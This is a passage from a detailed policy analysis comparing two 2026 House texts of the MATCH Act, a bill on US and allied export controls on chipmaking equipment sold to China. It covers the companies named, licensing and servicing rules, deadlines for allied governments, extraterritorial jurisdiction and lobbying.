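The April 2 bill also named 15 companies in its "sense of Congress", a non-binding opening statement of opinion. It described them as "engaged in efforts to produce advanced-node integrated circuits" and especially important to Military-Civil Fusion, Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. They were SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and ten equipment companies: AMEC, E-Town Semiconductor, NAURA, Piotech, ACM Research, PNC Process Systems, Skyverse, SMEE, Kingsemi and Hwatsing.

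The substitute keeps the general statement but deletes all 15 names. The deletion makes little practical difference for toolmakers, because the definition still covers any company that makes chipmaking equipment and is based in China or has a Chinese parent. Hua Hong gains more, because under the original text supporters of tighter controls could have cited Congress's stated view that it was working towards advanced chips if officials disagreed on that point.

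The duty to explain and certify any omission covers both listed equipment and listed companies, but after the deletions the substitute lists no companies, so the duty applies only to equipment.

Some press coverage missed these changes. Tom's Hardware wrote that after the April 16 revision the five named firms "remain in the bill without modification". The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*, published after the committee vote, still described the bill as naming all five, with their subsidiaries and affiliates. That description fits the April 2 bill and closely matches the launch press release from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, but it is wrong for the April 20 substitute, which the committee used as its base text. Another Tom's Hardware article, based on the Reuters story, correctly mentioned only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

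The substitute no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, but it can still cover their plants. It applies to any plant in China that makes advanced-node chips, except existing foreign-owned plants. McGuire told Congress that allied toolmakers keep staff at fabs that include Huawei facilities. If those facilities make chips above the thresholds, the substitute covers them just as the April 2 bill did.

The substitute could delay the restrictions on new Huawei plants. The April 2 bill would have covered a plant from the day construction began. The substitute would cover it only if it is "engaged in the production" of advanced-node chips, and a fab has to buy and install its machines before it can produce anything. Unless officials interpret "engaged" to include a plant that is still being fitted out, allied companies could legally sell it much of its equipment before the restrictions began. American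 companies would still need licences because Huawei is already on the Entity List, which would preserve the imbalance between American and allied sellers that the sponsors set out to remove.

### Three plants under both texts

The April 2 bill would have covered a SMIC subsidiary's plant even if the subsidiary made only older chips and neither it nor the plant was under US restrictions on January 1, 2026. The plant would have been covered because SMIC controls it, and would have stayed covered after a sale.

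Under the substitute, the SMIC subsidiary's plant is probably not covered. It makes no advanced chips, and it isn't "restricted" if that word refers to the plant. Even if the word refers to the company, a toolmaker could argue that the relevant company is the unrestricted subsidiary, since section 5949 covers subsidiaries as entities in their own right. Officials could reply that SMIC owns the plant and is restricted. An older plant whose operator is itself on the Entity List is very likely covered, because the operator already needs licences for US goods, even if BIS used to approve many of them.

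The April 2 bill covered a Hua Hong mature-node plant by name. The substitute does not cover it, because Hua Hong is not named in section 5949, the plant makes no advanced-node chips and the company is not a toolmaker. American, Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling the plant anything not under countrywide control, subject to other rules. They could not sell it an immersion DUV scanner, which the substitute restricts throughout China. If the plant started making chips at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, it would become a key facility, but officials would first have to find out that it was making them.

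The April 2 bill covered every CXMT plant, however old its products. Under the substitute, a CXMT plant making DRAM above the January 2025 thresholds is covered both for the chips it makes and as a CXMT facility that end-use rules already restricted. The Next Web reported that CXMT was aiming to produce HBM3, a type of stacked DRAM. A plant making such chips could be covered under the limit of 3,000 through-silicon vias even if its memory cells were too large to meet the size threshold.

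It is less clear whether a CXMT plant that makes only older DRAM is covered. It is not covered if "restricted" refers to individual plants, but it probably is if the word refers to companies. Even then, CXMT could argue that end-use rules restrict some of its activities without restricting the company as a whole.

### Buying for an old plant, using in an advanced one

Lawmakers said the April bill would stop the five companies from acquiring equipment for older facilities and later moving it to more advanced ones, according to *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (Bhakta, 2026). This argument for targeting whole companies applies to node-agnostic tools, which suit both older and advanced facilities.

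The Select Committee's evidence more directly supports a related worry, that Chinese chipmakers can keep buying through new companies faster than officials can list them. The committee found that Lam Research may have shifted some sales between 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese companies to newer "substitute entities", which Washington did not restrict until later, possibly December 2024. This does not show that anyone moved machines from an old plant to an advanced one. The committee stressed that it had not looked for illegal conduct and was not accusing any toolmaker of breaking the law.

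Whether this route remains open depends on the machine. For immersion scanners and the equipment in ECCN 3B001, the countrywide limit stops new sales to any Chinese-owned plant, so a mature-node plant cannot serve as a front. But many etch, deposition and inspection tools fall outside the limit. Under the substitute, a Hua Hong mature-node plant or an unrestricted SMIC affiliate could buy these tools, which the April 2 bill would have prevented.

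A different part of the bill directly addresses moving such a tool to an advanced plant afterwards. The substitute calls for allied governments to control "in-country transfer" to key facilities, meaning movement within China, whereas the equivalent request in the April 2 bill mentioned only exports and servicing. But if an ally refuses, the United States must ban shipments from that country to key facilities, and the ban mentions only exports and re-exports. Officials would also have to discover that a machine had moved. The Select Committee recommended location tracking and notices to BIS when toolmakers export equipment, but neither version of the bill requires them.

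The April 2 bill would not have fully closed the route either. Its common-ownership clause legally covered front companies, but officials would still have had to prove who controlled them. Before either version existed, McGuire argued that restrictions on named companies cannot keep up with China's rapid construction and complicated corporate structures, and that only countrywide controls on all equipment capable of advanced production would work reliably. If he is right, removing cryogenic etchers and much of 3B993 from the guaranteed countrywide list did more to keep this route open than dropping Hua Hong's name.

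Chinese companies may be able to avoid the controls without moving the machines. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* describes "wafer bridges", in which a chipmaker splits advanced production among several facilities to avoid controls on any one of them. A plant that carries out only a few of the steps could claim that it does not produce advanced chips. Under the April 2 bill, that claim would not have helped a plant owned by SMIC or Huawei, or one manufacturing at their direction. It could succeed under the substitute, unless officials decide that performing some of the steps counts as being engaged in production.

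## What changed for export licences and for servicing installed machines?

The revision also changed how officials would handle licence applications for the tools and factories that stayed covered. The April 2 bill required officials to refuse applications to export equipment or to service it. The April 20 substitute sets a presumption of denial for exports. It requires a licence for servicing but sets no policy of refusal. The substitute still requires the United States to prohibit exports from an allied country to key facilities if that country does not adopt matching controls.

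### The standards in the two texts

Much of the change comes from the definition of "countrywide controls". In the House bill of April 2, the term meant a licence requirement and a policy of denial for both exports and servicing. The House substitute of April 20 treats exports and servicing separately, and does the same for the targeted factories.

| Activity | April 2 bill | April 20 substitute |
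|---|---|---|
| Exporting listed tools to anywhere in China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing listed tools anywhere in China | Policy of denial | Licence required, no review policy stated |
| Exporting anything to a targeted factory under matching controls | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Exporting anything to a targeted factory from an ally without matching controls | Prohibited | Prohibited |
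| Servicing anything at a targeted factory | Policy of denial | Licence required, no review policy stated |

Freifeld described the servicing licence as a requirement for covered facilities. The substitute goes further. Its countrywide controls also cover servicing, so ASML would need a licence to repair an immersion scanner even at a Hua Hong plant that makes only older chips.

The exemption for existing foreign-owned plants may not cover servicing. Both texts exempt "exports" to those plants but do not mention servicing. Read literally, the April 2 bill would have required officials to refuse ASML permission to repair scanners at South Korean-owned plants in China, while the substitute would require ASML to apply for a licence. The drafters probably meant to exempt servicing as well.

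The surviving prohibition could make US controls stricter than the matching controls Japan is asked to adopt. Under matching controls, Japan would review a licence for a Tokyo Electron etcher bound for a key facility with a presumption of denial. Otherwise, the United States would have to apply controls "prohibiting" the shipment. The difference may be deliberate, since it gives allied companies a reason to prefer their own government's rules. But BIS might interpret "prohibiting" to allow licensed shipments, because US end-use controls usually forbid a shipment only if the seller has no licence. The substitute also requires officials to certify that exports to key facilities need a licence "reviewed under a licensing policy of a presumption of denial", which assumes that companies can still apply.

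### How often do applicants overcome a presumption of denial?

A company has little reason to apply for a licence under a policy of denial, but it has some chance of approval under a presumption of denial. Past approval figures make that chance look surprisingly good. JD Supra's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* reported that BIS approved about 69 percent of Huawei-related applications and more than 91 percent of those for SMIC, although both companies supposedly faced a presumption of denial.

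Those figures are a poor guide to the MATCH Act, because the presumption of denial for SMIC applied only to equipment for the most advanced production. BIS (2023) made a similar point about some well-known companies on the Entity List, and added that exporters mostly apply for licences they expect officials to approve.

The approval rate also depends on whether one counts applications that BIS returns without a decision. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that counting them lowered the average approval rate for exports to China in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 from above 90 percent to 73 percent. In one set of 66 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates, the House Select Committee on the CCP found 39 approvals, 5 denials, 13 returns and 9 cases still pending. The committee thought the approved equipment was very likely not advanced.

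The substitute's presumption of denial is much broader than the one applied to SMIC. For a key facility, it covers every item that US law can control, so the approval rate should be lower. The rate would depend on how officials interpret "presumption of denial", which the substitute does not define. One lawmaker had earlier wanted the law or regulations to define it as refusal in essentially every case, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. Under that definition, changing from a policy of denial to a presumption of denial would have made almost no difference.

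Delay can have the same effect as refusal when a fab needs a broken scanner repaired. Applications involving China took about 77 days on average in fiscal 2022, compared with 40 for all cases, according to China Economic Review's *70% approval rate for US-China export licenses in 2022*. A July letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff and that licence reviews had slowed "to a trickle".

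### What servicing involves

The definition of servicing is identical in the two texts. It covers any servicing of equipment or components, "whether in-person or remote", and lists these examples:

- installation, calibration, repair, overhauling and refurbishing;
- testing, diagnosing, troubleshooting, and updating software or firmware;
- training, field services, technical assistance and application support engineering;
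- customization, process adjustments, and passing on industry best practices for maintenance.

Much of this work keeps a lithography machine precise. McGuire told Congress that a DUV scanner moves the wafer and the patterned plate at great speed while keeping them aligned to within a few nanometres. Small shifts in the optics or the moving stages can ruin that alignment without stopping the machine, so engineers have to measure and correct them. Parts also wear out. For example, when the excimer laser that produces a scanner's light is exhausted, at least one ASML engineer has to replace it, according to ChinaTalk. The new laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton.

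Etch tools wear out differently because the plasma that cuts the wafer also attacks the inside of the chamber. Engineers regularly open the chamber, clean it and replace worn parts. They then have to check that the tool still cuts to the right depth across the whole wafer.

Software helps engineers find faults before they stop production. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* says its customer support engineers use AI in machine diagnostics to make preventive maintenance more efficient. Some of the information may be available only to ASML. *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer with 30 years in lithography, says that ASML's scanners generate data that even the fabs running them cannot see.

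The substitute's softer rule for servicing may therefore allow less repair work than it seems to. Sending a replacement laser to a key facility is an export, so it would face a presumption of denial or, if it were shipped from an ally without matching controls, a prohibition. A firmware update is listed as servicing, but US rules also treat software as an item that companies export. Officials could license an engineer to realign a scanner at the plant, then refuse a licence for the part needed to finish the repair.

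Parts already in China could offer a way around the prohibition for some tools, because it mentions only exports and re-exports. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, which news reports cited by the Select Committee say it is upgrading. The countrywide controls do cover transfers within China, but only of chokepoint equipment and components.

### Who could service Chinese fabs in 2026

McGuire testified that the US licence requirement for servicing equipment at China's advanced fabs led all American companies to stop on-site and remote maintenance there. They could still work at unrestricted plants making older chips.

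Dutch and Japanese companies could also keep working at the advanced fabs. ChinaTalk reported in 2026 that they could service even models they were no longer allowed to sell to China.

Washington had been trying to change this for years. The Biden administration urged the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines sold before Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China* later cited a report that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts expire, apparently for its best immersion machines. So the Netherlands already licensed some of this work, but later accounts from McGuire and ChinaTalk suggest that no general halt followed.

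According to ChinaTalk, allied companies earn up to 25 percent of their income from servicing tools in China. That figure is hard to believe for ASML, which earned 24 percent of its revenue from China in the first quarter of 2025, including machine sales.

US law cannot reach a Dutch engineer as easily as an American one, so the substitute suggests using General Prohibition 10, which restricts dealings with goods involved in an export violation. McGuire and the Select Committee had both recommended this, but the April 2 bill did not mention it. BIS would declare that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired equipment illegally, or will probably make chips that break the rules, and that anyone servicing tools there therefore needs a licence. ASML could object that it sold a particular scanner lawfully. BIS would then have to rely on its claim about the chips the fab will probably make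 with it.

### Would the machines stop working?

McGuire thinks that without ASML, China probably could not keep its DUV machines running and its advanced production would decline. He argues that with ASML's help, China may be able to maintain its 7-nanometre production for the foreseeable future. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who go further, saying all the affected tools could be inoperable within a year.

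ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would suddenly stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and Chinese fabs could offer them higher pay to stay on after their employers left. The specialists ASML sends from abroad would be harder to replace. For parts, a fab might turn to a Chinese laser maker such as Beijing RSLaser or to one of the many unauthorised suppliers. Some fabs already use reverse engineering and grey-market components to improve the overlay and output of ASML scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, which cites the Financial Times.

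SMIC's most advanced plant lost access to US companies' technology and maintenance, yet McGuire says it has kept operating, expanded its capacity and improved its yields. This counts against the one-year forecast for etch and deposition tools, although allied companies were still helping the plant and may have replaced some of the American machines. There is little evidence here about scanners, because ASML never withdrew. ChinaTalk also describes lithography as the weak point, and says that losing ASML's machines might end advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years.

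A gradual decline seems more likely than a sudden stop. Fabs could take parts from some scanners to keep others running, and McGuire counts 90 immersion machines bought in 2024 alone. Production of advanced chips would probably suffer first, since making them without EUV requires many precisely aligned exposures. Plants making older chips could tolerate less accurate scanners for longer.

Chinese-made scanners could not quickly replace the installed machines. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Aishengna, a state-backed Shanghai company, was expected to make about five DUV machines that year and roughly 20 in 2027. It also reported that the company's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has 350 of ASML's advanced scanners in operation.

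@lithos_graphein fears that a cutoff would help Aishengna close that gap. Once ASML left, Aishengna could service the abandoned scanners, copy them part by part and learn from their data how to build its own. The argument is plausible, though fabs in China already have the machines and are reverse-engineering parts of them. A cutoff would, however, remove the fabs' incentive to protect their relationship with ASML. The danger also depends on the scanners continuing to run, because if they failed within a year, a Chinese company would have far less operating data to study.

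The Select Committee suggested an exception that might address this concern. BIS would grant servicing licences only where the work is needed to ensure "the integrity of the underlying export-controlled item", and the Committee gave some lithography machines as an example. The April 2 bill's policy of denial would have ruled out such licences, but the substitute permits them.

### What the administration could decide

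Under the substitute, an administration could approve most servicing requests, refuse them all or leave them pending. If it left them pending, the work would stop, because engineers would need a licence to do it. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries, and BIS had not approved, denied or returned any of these applications when the Select Committee reviewed them. ASML could still supply the customers from the Netherlands, but the MATCH Act might prevent that.

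Allied governments would gain similar discretion. Under the substitute, Washington would ask them to require licences for servicing but would not ask them to presume denial. The Dutch government could create a licence for ASML's engineers, grant it routinely, and still claim to have complied.

The act would fix the presumption of denial for exports for five years, whereas an administration can now change such policies by regulation. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved certain AI chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). The substitute would prevent a similar change for chokepoint equipment, but it does not protect as clearly against lenient servicing rules.

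The scaled-back bill contains one phrase that could restore much of the original strictness. Officials must certify to Congress each year that servicing at key facilities requires a US or allied licence and that applications "are reviewed under the same standard". The preceding paragraph sets a presumption of denial for exports, so the phrase most naturally means that servicing applications face that presumption too. But it could also mean that Washington and its allies must treat applications alike. The provisions that impose the servicing requirement support this second reading, because they apply the presumption to exports but not to servicing. An administration could therefore rely on those provisions to let ASML's engineers keep working or cite the certification to keep them out.

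## How did the deadline for allied governments change, and what follows if they miss it?

The April 20 substitute gives allied governments 240 days after enactment to match the American controls, up from 150 in the April 2 bill. It also lists more legal means of extending American controls to exports from countries that miss the deadline. But it adds a rule about controls that allies do not match, and a reluctant administration could cite that rule as a reason to wait.

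### The two timetables

Suppose the act became law on January 1, 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives bill of April 2 and the U.S. House of Representatives substitute of April 20 would then produce these dates:

| Step | April 2 bill | April 20 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First review of tools and factories | Day 60: March 2 | Day 90: April 1 |
| Account of diplomacy to Congress | Briefing, day 90: April 1 | Report, day 120: May 1 |
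| First annual report | Day 180: June 30 | Day 180: June 30 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150: May 31 | Day 240: August 29 |
| Deadline with the one-time waiver | 90 days more: August 29 | 60 days more: October 28 |

The ordinary deadline under the substitute is therefore the latest deadline possible under the April 2 bill. The 150-day figure was correct when FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, published it on the day the bill was introduced. It was out of date by the time ChinaTalk used it after the committee vote and the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) repeated it in June.

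Most of the added time is for negotiation. Officials cannot ask the Netherlands or Japan to adopt a list of tools and factories until it is written. The April 2 bill left 90 days between the review and the deadline, and the substitute leaves 150. If waivers are used, the gap grows by less, from 180 days to 210.

Even this looks tight, judging by the last big round of alignment. Japan's licence rules took effect about nine months after the American controls of October 2022, and the Dutch limits on newer immersion scanners came later. On the same schedule, Japan would miss a 240-day deadline but might make it with the waiver, and the Netherlands would miss the deadline even with the waiver. The allies would start from a better position this time, since they already have controls to amend and have been able to read the bill since April 2026. But CSIS expects the Dutch and Japanese to need slow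 and difficult legislation before they could join a new arrangement on DUV equipment.

The delay also gives Chinese fabs more time to buy immersion lithography machines. At the 2024 rate, they could buy roughly 22 more in another 90 days, if ASML could deliver them and the Dutch government allowed the exports.

The substitute moved the deadline but left the first annual report due on day 180, which seems to be an oversight by the drafters. In that report, officials must certify that exports of the listed tools already require a US or allied licence. The report was due 30 days after the controls under the April 2 bill, but is due 60 days before them under the substitute. Officials would therefore have to certify on June 30, 2027 that licences are already required, though the act does not require them until August 29.

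### A shorter waiver, and one that is hard to use

Both versions allow one extension, on similar conditions. Officials must certify that the delay serves national security despite the risk of stockpiling, and that "an allied supplier country or countries" are taking concrete, verifiable steps towards matching controls. They must also tell Congress what they have done to stop China from stockpiling in the meantime. Because only one country needs to be taking such steps, progress by Japan could give the Netherlands more time too.

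The substitute adds that the Commerce Secretary may not use the waiver in a way that would "result in or allow" allied controls to have less practical effect than American ones, or that would harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied competitors. Taken literally, this nearly cancels the waiver, because officials would need an extension only if some ally's controls were still weaker than American ones, and granting it would allow that gap to continue for up to 60 days. A more workable reading is that the waiver must not leave a lasting gap.

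The substitute also narrows the waiver so that it extends only the date for judging the allies. In the April 2 bill, the waiver extended every deadline in the subsection, including the one for tightening the rules on American equipment. Under the substitute, Commerce would have to publish new rules for Lam Research and Applied Materials by August 29 even if Tokyo Electron had until October 28, which is the kind of disadvantage that the new limit forbids. Commerce could probably avoid this conflict by publishing the rules on time and delaying their effective date, because the substitute sets a date only for publication.

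### What happens at the deadline

Under the substitute, the deadline would set off the following steps:

1. Commerce publishes regulations that bring all American-made chokepoint equipment under countrywide controls and put comprehensive restrictions on the key Chinese factories.
2. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has matching controls in place, or send Congress a list of the countries that do not.
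3. Without the certification, Commerce applies countrywide controls to chokepoint equipment shipped from the listed countries, requires a licence for servicing at key factories, and prohibits shipments from those countries to the factories.
4. When it imposes these controls, BIS writes to the chief executives of the companies that make the equipment and components, setting out their obligations and the penalties.
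5. If a listed country later adopts matching controls, officials may lift or change the American ones. If it then weakens its own, they have 60 days to put the American controls back.

A certification requires every supplier country to comply, and there are more of these countries than press coverage suggests. In Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), a record of written answers to the Dutch parliament, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma named South Korea and Germany alongside Japan as countries whose companies make chipmaking equipment. If only Germany failed to comply, officials could not certify, and the new export controls would apply only to Germany. But the servicing rule covers all servicing at key factories, so a Japanese engineer might need an American licence because Germany had not complied.

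An administration that wanted to protect ASML would have some room to do so. The substitute sets a deadline for the certification or list, but not for step 3, which follows. The export controls in step 3 apply to countries that officials have listed. If officials sent Congress neither a certification nor a list, they would break the law, but Commerce would have no named ally to apply the controls to. The April 2 bill had both weaknesses.

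Step 5 has another gap, because the duty to restore controls applies only where officials have previously lifted or modified them. A country that matched in time, was certified and relaxed its rules a year later would never have faced the extended American controls, so there would be nothing to restore. Officials would have to use their general powers instead. For countries the clause covers, the substitute is stricter than the April 2 bill, because weakening now includes "licensing administration policies or practices". A government that kept its rules on paper but approved most applications could lose its exemption.

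### How American law would reach a Dutch scanner

Both the original bill and the version narrowed in April 2026 extend US export control jurisdiction to any foreign product with "more than zero percent" controlled US content. The usual threshold is 25 percent.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the United States already applies a zero threshold to many chipmaking tools bound for China if they contain an American chip, and to scanners in the NXT:1980i's class if a fab will use them for advanced logic chips. The MATCH Act would make the United States defer less to allies. The existing scanner rule stops applying once the exporting country puts the machine on its own control list, even if that country then grants licences freely. Under the Act, the ally's controls would need to have the same practical effect as the American ones.

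The April 2 bill named two ways for officials to extend US controls. They could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine or restrict the use of essential components that US law already covers. In the second case, Commerce might let an American light source go to the Netherlands only on condition that ASML not install it in a scanner for China. Commerce would not be claiming to regulate a Dutch machine directly, but the effect on ASML would be much the same.

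The substitute keeps both and adds others. Officials could withdraw the exemptions that BIS gave allied countries in December 2024. This is probably the quickest method, since Commerce would only have to delete countries from a list. The list, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), includes Germany but not South Korea, so this step would not change South Korea's position.

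Officials could also "clarify" General Prohibition 10 and section 764.2 of the export rules. Under General Prohibition 10, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, nobody may sell, finance, transport, store, use or "otherwise service" an item subject to US rules while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Section 764.2(e) of the bureau's enforcement rules is nearly identical. Both cover many people besides engineers, including the bank that finances a scanner and the company that ships it.

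Both provisions depend on knowledge, and a chief executive who had received one of the letters could hardly claim later not to have known about the controls. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, heavy fines and loss of access to US-controlled goods, according to *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law. For a company that depends on American parts, losing access may be the most serious penalty.

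The substitute would give companies one new way to influence these decisions by requiring officials to let industry and the public share information in confidence. The requirement covers everything in the section, including the judgment on allied controls. For example, Lam could submit evidence that Japan was approving too many licences, and Tokyo Electron could submit evidence to the contrary.

### Must Washington tighten its own rules if the allies have not?

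The substitute adds a rule of construction, an instruction on how to read the rest of the act, that was not in the April 2 bill. Under this rule, nothing in the act "may be construed to direct" officials to enact unilateral controls where any ally's controls lack the same practical effect. The rule guards against a repeat of October 2022, when American companies lost sales that their allied competitors could still make.

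This is hard to reconcile with the duty to publish tighter American rules by day 240, which applies whether or not the allies have acted. Under one reading, if Japan had done nothing by August 29, 2027, Commerce would not have to tighten the rules on Lam's etchers, because Japan's controls on Tokyo Electron's etchers would be weaker. Japan could then block the American controls by doing nothing.

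That reading would keep the bill's main threat from ever taking effect. The act extends American controls to allied exports only when an ally has failed to match those controls. If the rule of construction suspended every duty in that situation, it would also suspend the duty to extend them. Courts and agencies normally read a statute as a whole and try to give effect to all of its language. Both principles appear in a legal manual from GAO, the congressional audit office.

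The reading that best satisfies those principles would require Commerce to tighten the rules for Lam and extend them to Tokyo Electron at the same time, so that neither company could sell what the other could not. This reading fits the sponsors' aim and gives every clause an effect, but it stretches the wording a little, because American controls on Japanese exports are not literally Japan's controls.

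A hawkish administration would have two other arguments for going ahead. First, the rule says only that the act does not "direct" unilateral controls, and Commerce can already impose them without being directed. Second, the rule refers to the "covered agency heads", meaning the head of BIS and the Secretary of State, while the substitute has the Commerce Secretary write the regulations. The second argument is weak because BIS is part of the Commerce Department and would write them anyway.

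The head of the Commerce Department would probably make the final decision. Both versions of the bill apply the Export Control Reform Act's provisions on judicial review, which *Out of Control* says leave only narrow openings for a lawsuit. An American toolmaker that thought Commerce had acted too early would have a better chance of persuading Congress than a judge.

### The objection to extraterritorial controls

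A country can normally make law for its own territory and nationals. International law also recognises a "protective principle", under which a state may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad if that conduct threatens its security. *Out of Control* accepts that this principle can justify controls on specific dangerous products, or on a narrow list of dangerous buyers. It objects to American rules that stop nearly all goods from reaching hundreds of commercial companies, and it argues that a state must invoke national security in good faith. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel similarly warned governments against relabelling trade interests as security interests.

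By that test, the MATCH Act is easier to defend than the rules the comment criticises. The countrywide limit covers particular tools with an obvious link to advanced chips. The ban on shipments to key factories is harder to defend because it could cover an office computer, but it affects relatively few buyers. The Act is weakest on motive. A Dutch lawyer would quote Ricketts's complaint, in the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, that the present rules put "American companies last", as well as the substitute's limit on the waiver, which explicitly protects American technology leadership against allied companies.

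It is less clear where the lawyer would take the case. The International Court of Justice could not hear it without American consent. The World Trade Organization could, but the United States has blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body, so Washington could appeal an unfavourable ruling and leave it suspended indefinitely. American courts would follow a clear act of Congress even if it conflicted with international law. The bill would also remove one of the comment's better arguments, that Congress never expressly authorised such a broad claim over foreign goods.

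The objection therefore matters mainly in diplomacy. Sjoerdsma told parliament on May 12, 2026 that the Dutch government opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect because each country is responsible for its own export controls. He added that EU law requires those controls to be neutral between countries and each application to be judged on its merits, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of denial for China. But both versions of the bill accept "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", so the Dutch could in principle keep case-by-case review and refuse nearly everything. In further answers on June 15, he said that European law offers ways to soften the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but would not speculate about using them (Tweede Kamer, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip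 controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that he took his concerns to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in June.

Allies also worry about being caught between the United States and China. Days after the committee vote, China's commerce ministry warned of disruption to semiconductor supply chains (MLex, *China opposes US MATCH Act, warns of global trade disruption, countermeasures*, 2026). Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial laws and a list of organisations that help carry out those laws. If American law barred ASML from repairing a scanner, complying could put the company on that list. In a recent example from CSIS, American pressure contributed to the Dutch government's intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China retaliated, and Honda had to shut down production in Mexico.

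### The sponsors' reply

Supporters answer that Washington has already tried persuasion. ChinaTalk argues that talks with the Dutch and Japanese have gone on since the Biden administration, but servicing and some sales to advanced Chinese fabs continue. On the day of the committee vote, Baumgartner argued that America and its allies must move "in lockstep", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances MATCH Act*.

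ChinaTalk compares this with a bad precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration, with little consultation, ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to resume work, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of talks and threatens the income of only a few companies, whereas European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply. It adds that the Dutch and Japanese already tacitly accept American jurisdiction when the United States uses it to stop smuggling of banned tools.

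The last point is the weakest, because letting Washington chase smugglers helps the Dutch government enforce its own policy, while the MATCH Act would override that policy for sales the government has chosen to allow. The point about years of talks is stronger, and the nearly $3 billion of equipment that ASML sold to restricted Chinese buyers in 2024 supports it. But diplomacy also stalled on the American side. CSIS reports that BIS has sharply cut its staff's contact with foreign governments, restricted travel to the Wassenaar Arrangement and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. BIS would have to complete its review in 90 days and then help persuade every supplier country in the remaining 150 days.

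## Why was the bill scaled back, and why did the immersion DUV limit stay?

Reuters reported that the April 2 bill had alarmed equipment makers in the United States and abroad, but did not say who asked for which change. The evidence that lobbying narrowed the bill is therefore circumstantial. Several toolmakers were lobbying on it, and many of the changes helped them. The survival of the immersion DUV limit is easier to explain. The sponsors had used those machines from the start as their example of a tool that China needs and cannot build, and no American company makes them.

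### What is on record

The expert who called the bill a "runaway train" was referring to how much it had grown. According to Freifeld, it aimed to make allies match American controls but also added new countrywide limits and broad restrictions on particular companies. Matching alone would have cost American toolmakers little, because they already follow the American rules, but the additions would have reduced their sales too.

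Other outlets went further than Freifeld in explaining why the bill was narrowed. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026), a republished version of the same story, has a summary line that credits "pushback from allies and US tech companies", but the article itself does not make that claim. Tom's Hardware also attributed the narrowing to industry pushback, and National Technology News' *US lawmakers narrow scope of China chip curbs bill* mentioned industry warnings about supply chains. Both relied on the Reuters story, so they do not independently confirm the cause.

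On the day of the committee vote, Freifeld's *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* cited one source who said that Tokyo Electron, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were lobbying on the bill. The story did not report what they wanted or when they had started. It also noted that the Commerce Department had posted photographs that month of ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, meeting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. ASML declined to comment when Baumgartner introduced the bill, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and again when Reuters saw the new draft.

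Lobbying disclosures signed in April explain little. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials companies, signed its first-quarter filing on April 20, the date of the substitute. The filing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), lists the STRIDE Act, which would have the State Department seek allied alignment through diplomacy, but not the MATCH Act. The omission means little, because the quarter ended two days before Baumgartner introduced his bill. Companies may still have seen the text earlier, since a U.S. House of Representatives copy has a drafting date of March 27.

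The Dutch foreign ministry told reporters in early April that it was not its place to comment on another country's draft legislation. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, records that by May 12 the government had privately taken its objections to members of Congress and the administration. The prime minister and two other ministers had also raised the matter while accompanying the Dutch king and queen on a visit to the United States. Sjoerdsma's answer does not date these contacts, so some may have come after the bill was scaled back.

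If Dutch pressure shaped the substitute, it failed on the main point, because the substitute keeps the bill's extraterritorial reach. Neither of Freifeld's April stories reports a position from the Japanese government. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands had discussed the bill with other countries, but he would not describe the talks.

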